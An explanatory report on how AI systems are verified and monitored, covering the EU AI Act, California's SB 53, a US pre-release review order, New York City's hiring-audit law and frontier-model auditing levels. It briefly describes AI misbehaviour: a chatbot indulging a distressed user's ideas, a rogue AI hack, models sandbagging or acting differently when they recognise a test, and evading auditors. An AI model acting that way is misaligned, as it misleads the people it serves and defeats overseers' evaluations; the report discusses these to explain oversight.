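# Verifying and monitoring AI systems: how compliance with AI rules is checked and how the checks can protect people

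## What is checked, who checks it, and how AI harms reach people

Companies, regulators and outside researchers verify and monitor AI systems to find out whether the systems, and the organisations that build and run them, follow the rules that apply to them. Many of their methods come from older fields such as product safety, financial auditing and arms control. Demand for these methods has grown because governments have started writing rules for AI and reports of harm keep rising. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems caused harm or came close to it, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Some of the increase may be because more people are looking for incidents.

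### Checking a claim and watching a system

Verifying an AI system means using evidence to establish whether a claim about the system or its maker is true. Suppose a software company claims that its hiring tool recommends women and men at similar rates. An examiner can run the tool on a few thousand past applications and compare the rates. The result holds for that version of the tool on those applications. If the company then updates the tool, or an employer who bought it for office jobs starts using it for warehouse jobs, the old result becomes a poorer guide to how the tool treats applicants now.

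Monitoring is there to catch that drift. It means repeated or continuous measurement of a system once people are using it. Its weakness is timing, since a monitor usually picks up a harm only after somebody has begun to suffer it. So a sensible set of rules asks for both. The EU's AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, does this for what it calls high-risk systems, meaning AI in a listed sensitive use such as recruitment or credit, or in a regulated product such as a medical device. The maker has to assess the system before selling it and, as the law firm Steptoe notes, has to keep a monitoring system and plan afterwards. (Most of the high-risk rules have yet to take effect; the dates are below.)

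An audit is a structured check of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. One auditor may run a hiring tool on thousands of test applications, while another may read the company's policies and interview its staff without testing the software. Both produce audit reports, so anyone relying on one needs to know which kind of audit it describes and whether the auditor was the company itself, a firm it hired, a public authority, or an outside researcher working without the company's permission.

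The law divides the organisations being checked into two roles, providers and deployers, with different duties. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work, as an employer does with a hiring tool. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the AI Act has banned "nudifier" tools, which turn pictures of real people into fake nudes without their consent. As the law firm Cooley explains, a provider breaks the ban by selling a tool meant for that purpose, or a more general tool that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a tool in order to make such images.

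The person in the picture is an affected person, not a provider or deployer. An affected person is anyone whose interests the system affects, whether or not they chose to use it.

### Three people and a small firm

AI harms reach people by different routes, and a check that works on one can be useless on another. Four invented cases serve as examples throughout.

The first is a woman applying for a job in an accounts department. The employer uses a vendor's software to score every application and shows recruiters only the top fifth. She gets a standard rejection email that doesn't mention the software. Even if she found out about it, she could learn little from her own score, because this kind of discrimination shows up only when someone compares many applicants.

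The second is a man in distress who talks to a general chatbot late at night for weeks. The chatbot goes along with ideas that a friend would have challenged. The evidence is a single long private conversation, which the provider stores and hardly anyone else can see. The user may be too distressed to complain.

The third is a hospital patient who has never used the AI system that harms her. Criminals use a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models, which can do many different tasks and serve as the base for many products) to break into the hospital's network, and the hospital cancels her operation. Terms of service, warning labels and better information for users don't protect her, because she isn't a user. She will probably never find out that a model was involved. Apart from the hospital's own defences, her protection depends on what the model's developer did before the attack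 to prevent misuse, and on whether anyone checked that work.

Organisations can also be at risk. Consider a five-person firm that sells letting agents an assistant for answering tenants' questions. The assistant runs on another company's model. The firm is legally the provider of its own product, yet it cannot inspect the underlying model, and a change in the model's behaviour can change the product overnight. The firm can also lose access to the model altogether. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) describes how the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market on 12 June 2026. A small firm whose product ran on one of them lost its supply for as long as the withdrawal lasted. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues) describes a milder effect of the same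 dependency, in which a government review delays access to new capabilities. Checks on AI can therefore protect this firm by showing it what it is buying, but they can also hurt it by delaying or cutting off its access to models.

### From rule to redress

Protecting people through a rule takes five steps. Someone writes the rule, someone produces evidence about whether companies keep it, someone examines the evidence and detects a breach, and someone with the power to do so makes the company correct it. Finally, the person already harmed gets redress, such as money or a new decision. For the job applicant, the steps would be a rule against discriminatory scoring, a stored record of scores, an examiner who compares them, an authority that orders the vendor to fix the tool, and a recruiter who looks at her application again. The first four steps can succeed without getting her an interview.

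The chain is only as good as its weakest link, and there are current examples of weakness at every one.

The rule itself may not cover the harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, did not cover this year's OpenAI hack. Under the definitions in *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), loss of control of a model is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term refers to events on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. A model's deception of its own developer counts only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An AI break-in that costs a company a few million dollars and injures nobody can fall outside these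 definitions.

Evidence may exist and still not reach the people who need it. California exempts incident reports under SB 53 from its public records law, and the public will instead get anonymised yearly summaries starting in 2027. The exemption is reasonable in part because a detailed account of a security failure can help the next attacker. But the hospital patient could not tell from such a summary whether it included her case.

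Someone has to check AI systems for violations to be detected. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the Act's amendment in July 2026, lists several EU member states that had yet to appoint the authorities responsible for supervising certain AI systems.

Correcting a problem with an AI system requires someone with the power to act on it. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules for general-purpose models in twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that almost every body set up to evaluate AI in those jurisdictions had no power to act on its findings. Only 22% of the provisions they catalogued were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction they studied placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

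Fines do not compensate people harmed by AI. Fines collected by the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, go into the EU's general budget under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Someone harmed by a model has to seek compensation under other laws.

When the chain does hold, a check can protect people in four ways, and they suit different victims.

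A check before release can stop a dangerous system from reaching people. This is by far the best outcome for a hospital patient, who has no later chance to protect herself. It is also the least precise kind of check, and the delay falls partly on small firms. Few laws currently work this way. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in their sample targeted what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system is able to do, so enforcement has to wait for harm.

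Monitoring can cut a harm short. When a distressed user's conversations with an AI system go wrong, a person or software needs to notice within days or even minutes. A yearly audit would come too late for that user, although it might help the next one.

Checking can make redress possible. With a stored record of scores and a credible comparison, an applicant who had only a suspicion can bring a case.

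Checking can also deter carelessness before anyone is harmed or inspected. If skipping a precaution saves a company *S*, the chance of being caught is *p* and the penalty is *F*, then the penalty alone deters only when *p* × *F* is greater than *S*. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. If the chance of being caught is 50%, the maximum penalty makes it unprofitable to skip precautions that cost less than $500,000. The companies that face this penalty have annual revenues above $500 million, so the cap is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawsuits and lost customers add to *F* in both places, and may well matter more to a large developer than California's penalty.

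### The law in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It covers providers anywhere in the world that put AI systems on the EU market. The duties on high-risk systems in listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them by sixteen months because parts of the system for checking compliance were not ready. According to the amendment's preamble, the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervising and assessing them.

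SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and puts heavier duties on those with revenues above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the state. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees with safety responsibilities who report concerns. The law does not require an outside audit. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess risk, so the company writes much of the standard that the state will hold it to. New York and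 Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A federal executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence, but whether the arrangement is voluntary in practice is disputed. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models came ten days after the order, and by the end of June, Lee reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration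 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot use its text to settle the dispute.

The EU dates in the table follow the amended Act and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Apply from | Binding now? |
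|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025; nudifiers and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| EU transparency duties | 2 August 2026; machine-readable marking for older AI generators from 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| EU duties on high-risk systems in listed uses (hiring, credit) | 2 December 2027 | No |
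| EU duties on high-risk AI in regulated products (medical devices) | 2 August 2028 | No |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| US federal framework for access before release | Order of 2 June 2026 | No, formally voluntary |

This timetable leaves the job applicant worst off. Ordinary discrimination law already protects her, but the AI Act's duties to test and document hiring tools do not yet bind vendors. Those duties would give an equality body records to request. They may never apply to the tool that scored her, because a high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. Cooley reads the exemption as also covering further copies of the same model. Older systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, so an applicant to a city council will eventually have protection that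 an applicant to a private company may lack.

Since August, the chatbot user in Europe has had a right to know that he is talking to a machine. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists the duty to tell him among those the amendment left unchanged. The right is useful, although he most likely knew already. The EU's duties on general-purpose models apply to the model behind the chatbot. SB 53 was not designed for harm to individual users like him, since its threshold is more than 50 victims in a single incident.

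On paper, the hospital patient has the most legal protection. The EU requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, SB 53 names cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and the federal tests assess cyber capability in particular. These measures all apply before or around the attack, through duties that developers owe to governments. The small firm is in a similar position under the federal order, which states that it creates no right enforceable against the United States.

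## Writing a rule that can be checked: the example of hiring tools

The EU's duties to test hiring tools are a year away, but New York City has had a narrower testing rule in force since July 2023. Its record shows how much a check depends on its protocol, the written procedure that sets out what the examiner looks at, with what access and method, how often, and what follows from the result. A protocol can be applied only to a known system, and finding those systems is New York's first difficulty.

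### Listing the systems

Inspectors can only check the AI tools they know about. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, whose office audits state and city government, examined how New York City's agencies govern their own use of AI. His sample included the police department and the Administration for Children's Services, which investigates reports of child abuse. A follow-up his office published in August 2026 found that the city still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use and relied on the agencies to report their own, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*. The trade outlet Smart Cities Dive reported that the city had only partly carried out each of the three 2023 recommendations. It had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its work on monitoring their accuracy and bias.

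The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That may well be progress, but a longer list doesn't show how many tools are missing from it. New York State has the same difficulty. Zou found in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (2026) that only 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies reported using AI in a way that could directly affect the public. Most of the others may use no such AI. But if each agency decides for itself what counts as a direct effect, agencies with embarrassing tools have the least reason to count them. Others may not know that software they bought years ago now contains AI.

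A second, independent list can help estimate how many tools the agencies failed to report. Suppose agencies report 60 tools, and a search of purchasing records finds 50, of which 30 are also on the agencies' list. The agencies then reported 60% of the tools that the search found. If they reported the rest at the same rate, their 60 tools are 60% of a total of about 100, and about 40 are missing from their list. This estimate assumes that the two lists miss tools independently. Free tools that staff use would tend to be missing from both lists, so the true total would probably be higher.

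New York City may get closer to such a check. A law that the City Council passed last year required the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. City Hall told City & State over the summer that the budget had six posts for the office, but City Hall had announced nothing further when the outlet reported on the audit.

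### What a protocol has to settle

Once a system is on a list, the protocol must specify ten things before testing starts. The table fills them in with invented details for the tool that scored the woman applying to the accounts department.

| Item | Protocol for her employer's tool | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Version 4.2 of the scoring tool, with this employer's settings | The vendor can quote an old result for new software |
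| Claim | The tool puts women and men, and applicants of each race, age group and disability status, in front of recruiters at similar rates | The check ends in figures that prove nothing either way |
| People protected | Everyone who applies for an accounts job, compared by sex, race, age and disability | Nobody looks at the group that the tool treats worst |
| Evidence | Scores and outcomes for every application in the past twelve months, with a count of those that lack personal data | The company can choose flattering months or make data up |
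| Access | The examiner sees the raw scores and the cut-off, and can run test applications | The examiner has to trust the company's summary |
| Measure and threshold | Each group's rate of passing the employer's real cut-off; the tool fails if one group's rate is below 80% of another's and chance is an unlikely explanation | Each side picks the statistic that suits it after seeing the results |
| Frequency | Every year | An old result stays in use indefinitely |
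| Responsible party | The employer commissions the check and the vendor must supply the data | Employer and vendor each point to the other |
| Events that void the result | A new version, a new cut-off or a new type of job | Applicants face an untested tool until the next yearly check |
| Action after a failure | The employer stops using the cut-off within 30 days, and recruiters read the rejected applications | The employer files the report and carries on |

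The threshold takes the most thought because it has to account for both the size of a gap and the possibility that it arose by chance. A limit on the ratio alone would fail many fair tools that happened to have few applicants, while a very large employer would fail a test for chance alone over a trivial gap. Under the protocol in the table, a result counts as a failure only if it fails both tests, so a small employer will hardly ever fail. Such an employer might have to combine several years of its own data for the check to be informative.

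The yearly check is there to catch slow changes in who applies, and the voiding events cover sudden ones such as a vendor's update.

### Local Law 144 and its arithmetic

New York City enacted Local Law 144, its rule on hiring tools, in 2021. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. It covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The implementing rules narrow this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way (the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

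An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to test whether its results differ by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the audit results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to offer one only where another law requires it, such as for a disabled applicant. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

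The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's selection rate. Suppose 1,000 men and 400 women apply, and the tool selects 200 of the men and 60 of the women. The rates are 20% and 15%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75.

A fair tool can also produce a gap by luck. To judge whether luck is a plausible explanation, an auditor can divide the gap by its standard error, which measures how far such a gap typically strays through chance alone:

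z = (0.20 − 0.15) / √(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 0.05 / 0.022 ≈ 2.3

Statisticians conventionally treat a z above about 2 as hard to attribute to chance. If the tool favoured neither sex, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about 2 of every 100 audits. At an employer a tenth of the size, the tool would select 20 of 100 men and 6 of 40 women. The rates and their ratio would be the same, but the standard error would roughly triple to 0.069 and z would fall to about 0.7. A tool that favoured neither sex would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time.

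With 1,400 applicants, a similar calculation puts the true ratio between about 0.58 and 0.98, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The larger employer's figures are therefore decent evidence that the tool disadvantages women, but much weaker evidence that the true ratio is below 0.8.

That last number matters because of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which US federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the best group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 uses the same ratio but sets no threshold. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the department has told employers in its published guidance that they need not act on an audit's outcome. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, has complied with this law and can keep using the tool. It may still be breaking other discrimination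 laws, which other bodies enforce, and in that case the ratio it published is evidence against it.

### Few employers published anything

An employer with a bad result therefore has a good reason not to publish it and, as one would expect, an early study found few published audits. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to act as conscientious job seekers. The students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

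Nobody outside the other 373 companies can say how many of them broke the law. Some may not use a hiring tool at all, some may give its score no more weight than other criteria, which takes it outside the definition, and others may have commissioned an audit without publishing it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an investigator finds no evidence that a company has complied but cannot treat that as a breach without knowing whether the rule applied. Two employers can use identical software and only one of them be covered by the law, depending on how each describes its hiring process. When the researchers' partner Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said that the law did not apply to them.

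The law would probably cover the woman applying to the accounts department, because her employer shows recruiters only the top fifth of applicants, chosen by score alone. But if the employer told its lawyers that recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, she would have no formal way under the law to challenge that description. Applicants also cannot sue under the law.

There is some direct evidence that employers withheld bad results. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Interviewees also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths threshold, yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and it did not answer when researchers asked about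 it. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general, though this evidence does not prove that employers hid bad audits on a large scale.

The penalties did little to counter the temptation. At $1,500 a day, a single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer comparing the two would also have seen that it was unlikely to be fined.

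Even the published reports were of little use to applicants. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average looking for a notice or a report, and often ran out of time. None of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Consumer Reports, in *New Research*, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the disclosures.

### What the published audits contained

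Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit that companies had posted under the law by early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register and some companies had replaced the previous year's report with the new one. They collected 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although according to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated tools.

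The results in this larger collection are worse than those in the earlier one. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. None came from comparing all women with all men, so the ratio of 0.75 in the worked example would have been unusual.

Many of the ratios may also be badly wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and the calculation leaves these people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants with no recorded group all belong to it, its true selection rate lies between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). Suppose the example with 400 women also had 100 applicants of unknown sex, all of them women. If the tool rejected all 100,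 the women's selection rate would be 60 / 500, or 12%, and their impact ratio 0.6. If it selected all 100, the rate would be 160 / 500, or 32%, and the ratio 1.6.

By this method, 70% of the ratios that the researchers could test might have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%. Either way, an audit with a lot of missing data can't support the claims some vendors made about their audits. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

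Some audits had little connection to how the tool was used. The law allows artificial test data when there are too few real applications, and 16% of the reports relied on such data. In at least one of them, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Auditors can also pool real data from many employers and kinds of job, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't tell which job the tool was for. In 86%, they couldn't find the date the employer first used it, which the law requires the employer to disclose. Without version numbers, they also couldn't tell whether a change between the 2023 and 2024 results came from the tool or from the data.

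The rules allowed most of this. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may even exclude particular periods from the data if the report discloses it. Auditors also differed in how they calculated the impact ratio, the one number that the rules define precisely. Dividing by the best group's rate, as the rules require, cannot give a ratio above 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one.

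### Enforcement by complaint

A determined enforcer could have caught many of these faults by reading the reports. In December 2025 the State Comptroller's office published an audit of the department's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, and called it ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the posting of results. (Their own firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits under the law.) No court has ruled on the 17, so some may turn out to be lawful, but the difference between one and 17 is too large to be explained by differences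 in judgment. The Comptroller's auditors attributed it to department staff not using their own enforcement workbook and not consulting the city's technology office, which was available to give technical help.

The choice of companies was also a weakness, because all 32 came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made. Reviewers who check only those companies can find bad audits but will miss any employer that never commissioned one.

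To find the rest, the department relied on complaints, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. One operator told a caller to take the complaint to the employer. A better phone line would help, but applicants who don't know that software scored them would still have nothing to report. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) observes that structured reviews are often the only way to detect a breach of this law. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative and rarely used it, though Wright and colleagues had believed it lacked that power. If the auditors are right, the department could have done much better under the law as written.

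The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to log and route complaints properly, to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, to consult the technology office, and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations that the Comptroller's auditors had found. These refusals undermine its claim about seeing no evidence of widespread non-compliance, because such evidence would have to come from the work it declined to do.

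In January 2026 the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists his early actions, including a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment with over $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees. None of the listed actions concerned Local Law 144. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by November the department had more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and had made algorithmic decision-making a priority. WilmerHale now advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

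City legislators are still collecting information and proposing new offices. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how automated employment tools affect employees. *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), from the local outlet Hoodline, describes a May bill that would create an AI oversight office inside the department. Levine has stressed enforcing existing laws, The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The first real sign of change under Local Law 144 would be a case against an employer that uses a hiring tool and has posted nothing.

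Other states have designed their rules differently. Since January 2026, Illinois has treated the use of AI in employment decisions as a civil rights violation where it has a discriminatory effect. It also forbids employers to use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. The Illinois rule prohibits the harm directly but doesn't require the yearly measurement that would reveal it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no audits. It covers any tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so employers have less room to argue that a tool isn't covered than they do under New York's definition. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that Connecticut courts may also consider an employer's testing for bias when they judge a discrimination claim. That gives employers a reason to test, whereas employers in New York have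 a reason to hide their results because they fear lawsuits.

### Passing the test and treating people unfairly

Even with better enforcement, the audit might measure the wrong thing. In the accounts department, only applicants who score in the top fifth get seen, but Local Law 144 has auditors of scoring tools compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 200 of 400 women do. Both rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1. The top fifth consists of 280 people. If 224 of them are men and 56 are women, then 22.4% of the men and 14% of the women get seen, a ratio of 0.625. An auditor who followed the rules correctly would miss this serious disadvantage to women.

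Pooling different jobs can also hide a gap. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 500 men and 20 of 200 women for accounts jobs, and 50 of 500 men and 40 of 200 women for reception jobs. Overall it selects 15% of the men and 15% of the women, so the pooled ratio is 1. But in accounts it selects women at half the rate of men, a ratio of 0.5. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role, as Dunham (2026) reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

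Equal rates also don't show that a tool picks the right people. A tool that drew names at random would give every large group a ratio close to 1, but it would reject good accountants as often as bad ones. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 provides a better test for any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to check for job relevance or to compare results by age or disability, so a tool that marks people down for a long illness can get a clean report.

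New York's design relies on other laws for any action on a bad ratio. One of these is disparate-impact law, the part of federal civil rights law that covers practices with a discriminatory effect. Burrows describes a campaign against it by the Trump administration. New York State, however, has amended its human rights law to address such practices, so applicants there can still rely on state law.

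A company that knows what the auditor will measure can widen the gap between that measure and the rule's aim. For example, a vendor can even out scores between groups around the median and leave differences at the top of the range. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring differences along the whole range of scores, in a way that reflects how employers use them, which would make this trick much harder. Outsiders can add a check that the company doesn't control, such as sending matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or race. Testing whether the scores predict good work is harder, because an employer learns how the people it hired performed but not how the people it rejected would have performed.

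All of these measures compare groups, so the woman in the example couldn't use them to find out whether the tool misread her application. She would need an explanation of her own result. Earlier versions of Connecticut's bill would have made employers state the core reasons for an adverse decision, but the legislature dropped that duty before the bill became law.

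## Choosing who checks and what they may see

New York's hiring law lets the employer choose and pay the auditor, who then has to negotiate for the data. Frontier developers spent much of 2026 working out similar arrangements for their own models, mostly without a law that specified how. The people who understand a model best usually work for its developer, and the officials who can demand answers often know the least about it.

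### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | Independence | Skill | Legal power | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | None | Know the system best | None, though managers can act on findings at once | The company, and cheaply |
| An auditor the company pays | Weakened by the hope of further fees | Varies, but can hire specialists | Only what the contract gives | The company |
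| A nonprofit evaluator inside the company | Has no fee to protect, but needs permission to stay | High on frontier models, with few staff | Only what the agreement gives | Mostly donors |
| A regulator | Independent of the company, but exposed to politics | Often short of specialists | Can demand evidence, fine and restrict | Taxpayers |

A company's own tests are necessary because nobody else can run as many as early. They also contain mistakes that insiders have little reason to look for. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but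 found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish it.

The best checker depends on who needs protection. A regulator suits the woman applying to the accounts department, because she needs someone who can force the employer and its vendor to hand over a year of scores, and comparing those scores takes only modest skill. The hospital patient needs a checker with rare technical skill who works inside the developer before release and can stop the release, but no checker in the table reliably offers all of that. The five-person firm that builds on another company's model can't afford to commission an audit of it, so it depends on somebody else publishing one.

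### What each step of access can establish

Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a model could help criminals break into the hospital's network, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop it.

An examiner with an ordinary account can ask the public product for help with an attack. If it produces a working attack, the safeguards have failed. The examiner learns much less from a refusal, because the model may lack the ability, a separate filter may have blocked the request, or a cleverer question might have succeeded. Researchers who work without the company's permission often have no more access than this.

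A developer interface lets the examiner's own software send thousands of requests and compare several versions of the model. The company can also switch off the filters around the model and reveal the reasoning the model writes before it answers. This access is enough to find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests. An examiner may still miss an ability that takes unusual skill to draw out, or misjudge a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

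An examiner with access to a model's internals can see its weights (the numbers set during training) and the values it computes while handling a request. The examiner can use these to look for sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. The methods are imperfect, and even a perfect examination of one model wouldn't show what the company does with it or which other models the company is running.

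To check whether a company followed its own safety policy, or reported only its favourable test results, an examiner needs training logs, records of how the company uses its computing power, the paperwork behind release decisions, and interviews with staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers have often arrived too late, when the final version was about to go on sale. A model can cause harm while only the company's own staff are using it, and the risk depends heavily on the procedures and monitoring around it. Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, points to this year's incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose so early in development that a test of the final version couldn't have caught it. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has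 an interest in the argument, but the timing of the incident supports it.

Records have gaps too, because a company can fail to write something down. Employees may say little to a visiting inspector if they fear for their jobs, which is one reason to have separate channels for whistleblowers.

More access isn't always better. Under a sensible protocol, checkers start from the claim and request whatever evidence could prove it false. They could answer the job applicant's question about discrimination with a year of scores and outcomes, and the hiring tool's weights would add very little.

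### What an auditor takes on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit's conclusion depends on the company's own claims. Higher levels also cover more of the company, from one system at AAL-1 to all of its models, hardware and decision-making at the top levels.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasible from (estimate of January 2026) |
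|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; developer interface, some internal documents, a few interviews | Most of what the company says, including that it has no undisclosed systems that matter | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, samples of training logs, compute records, interviews across departments | That the records it didn't sample resemble those it did, and that nobody is deliberately deceiving it | Early to mid-2026 |
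| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to internals, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That nobody is deceiving it skilfully enough to beat the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tests of the hardware | Very little beyond the checking tools, which specialists also try to break | Possibly late 2027 |

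The paper described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice at the time. An auditor at that level might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. The hospital's insurer could take some comfort from that finding, but it would not cover the developer's other models. An auditor at AAL-2 would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model being tested is the one customers use. Those checks would catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not fraud.

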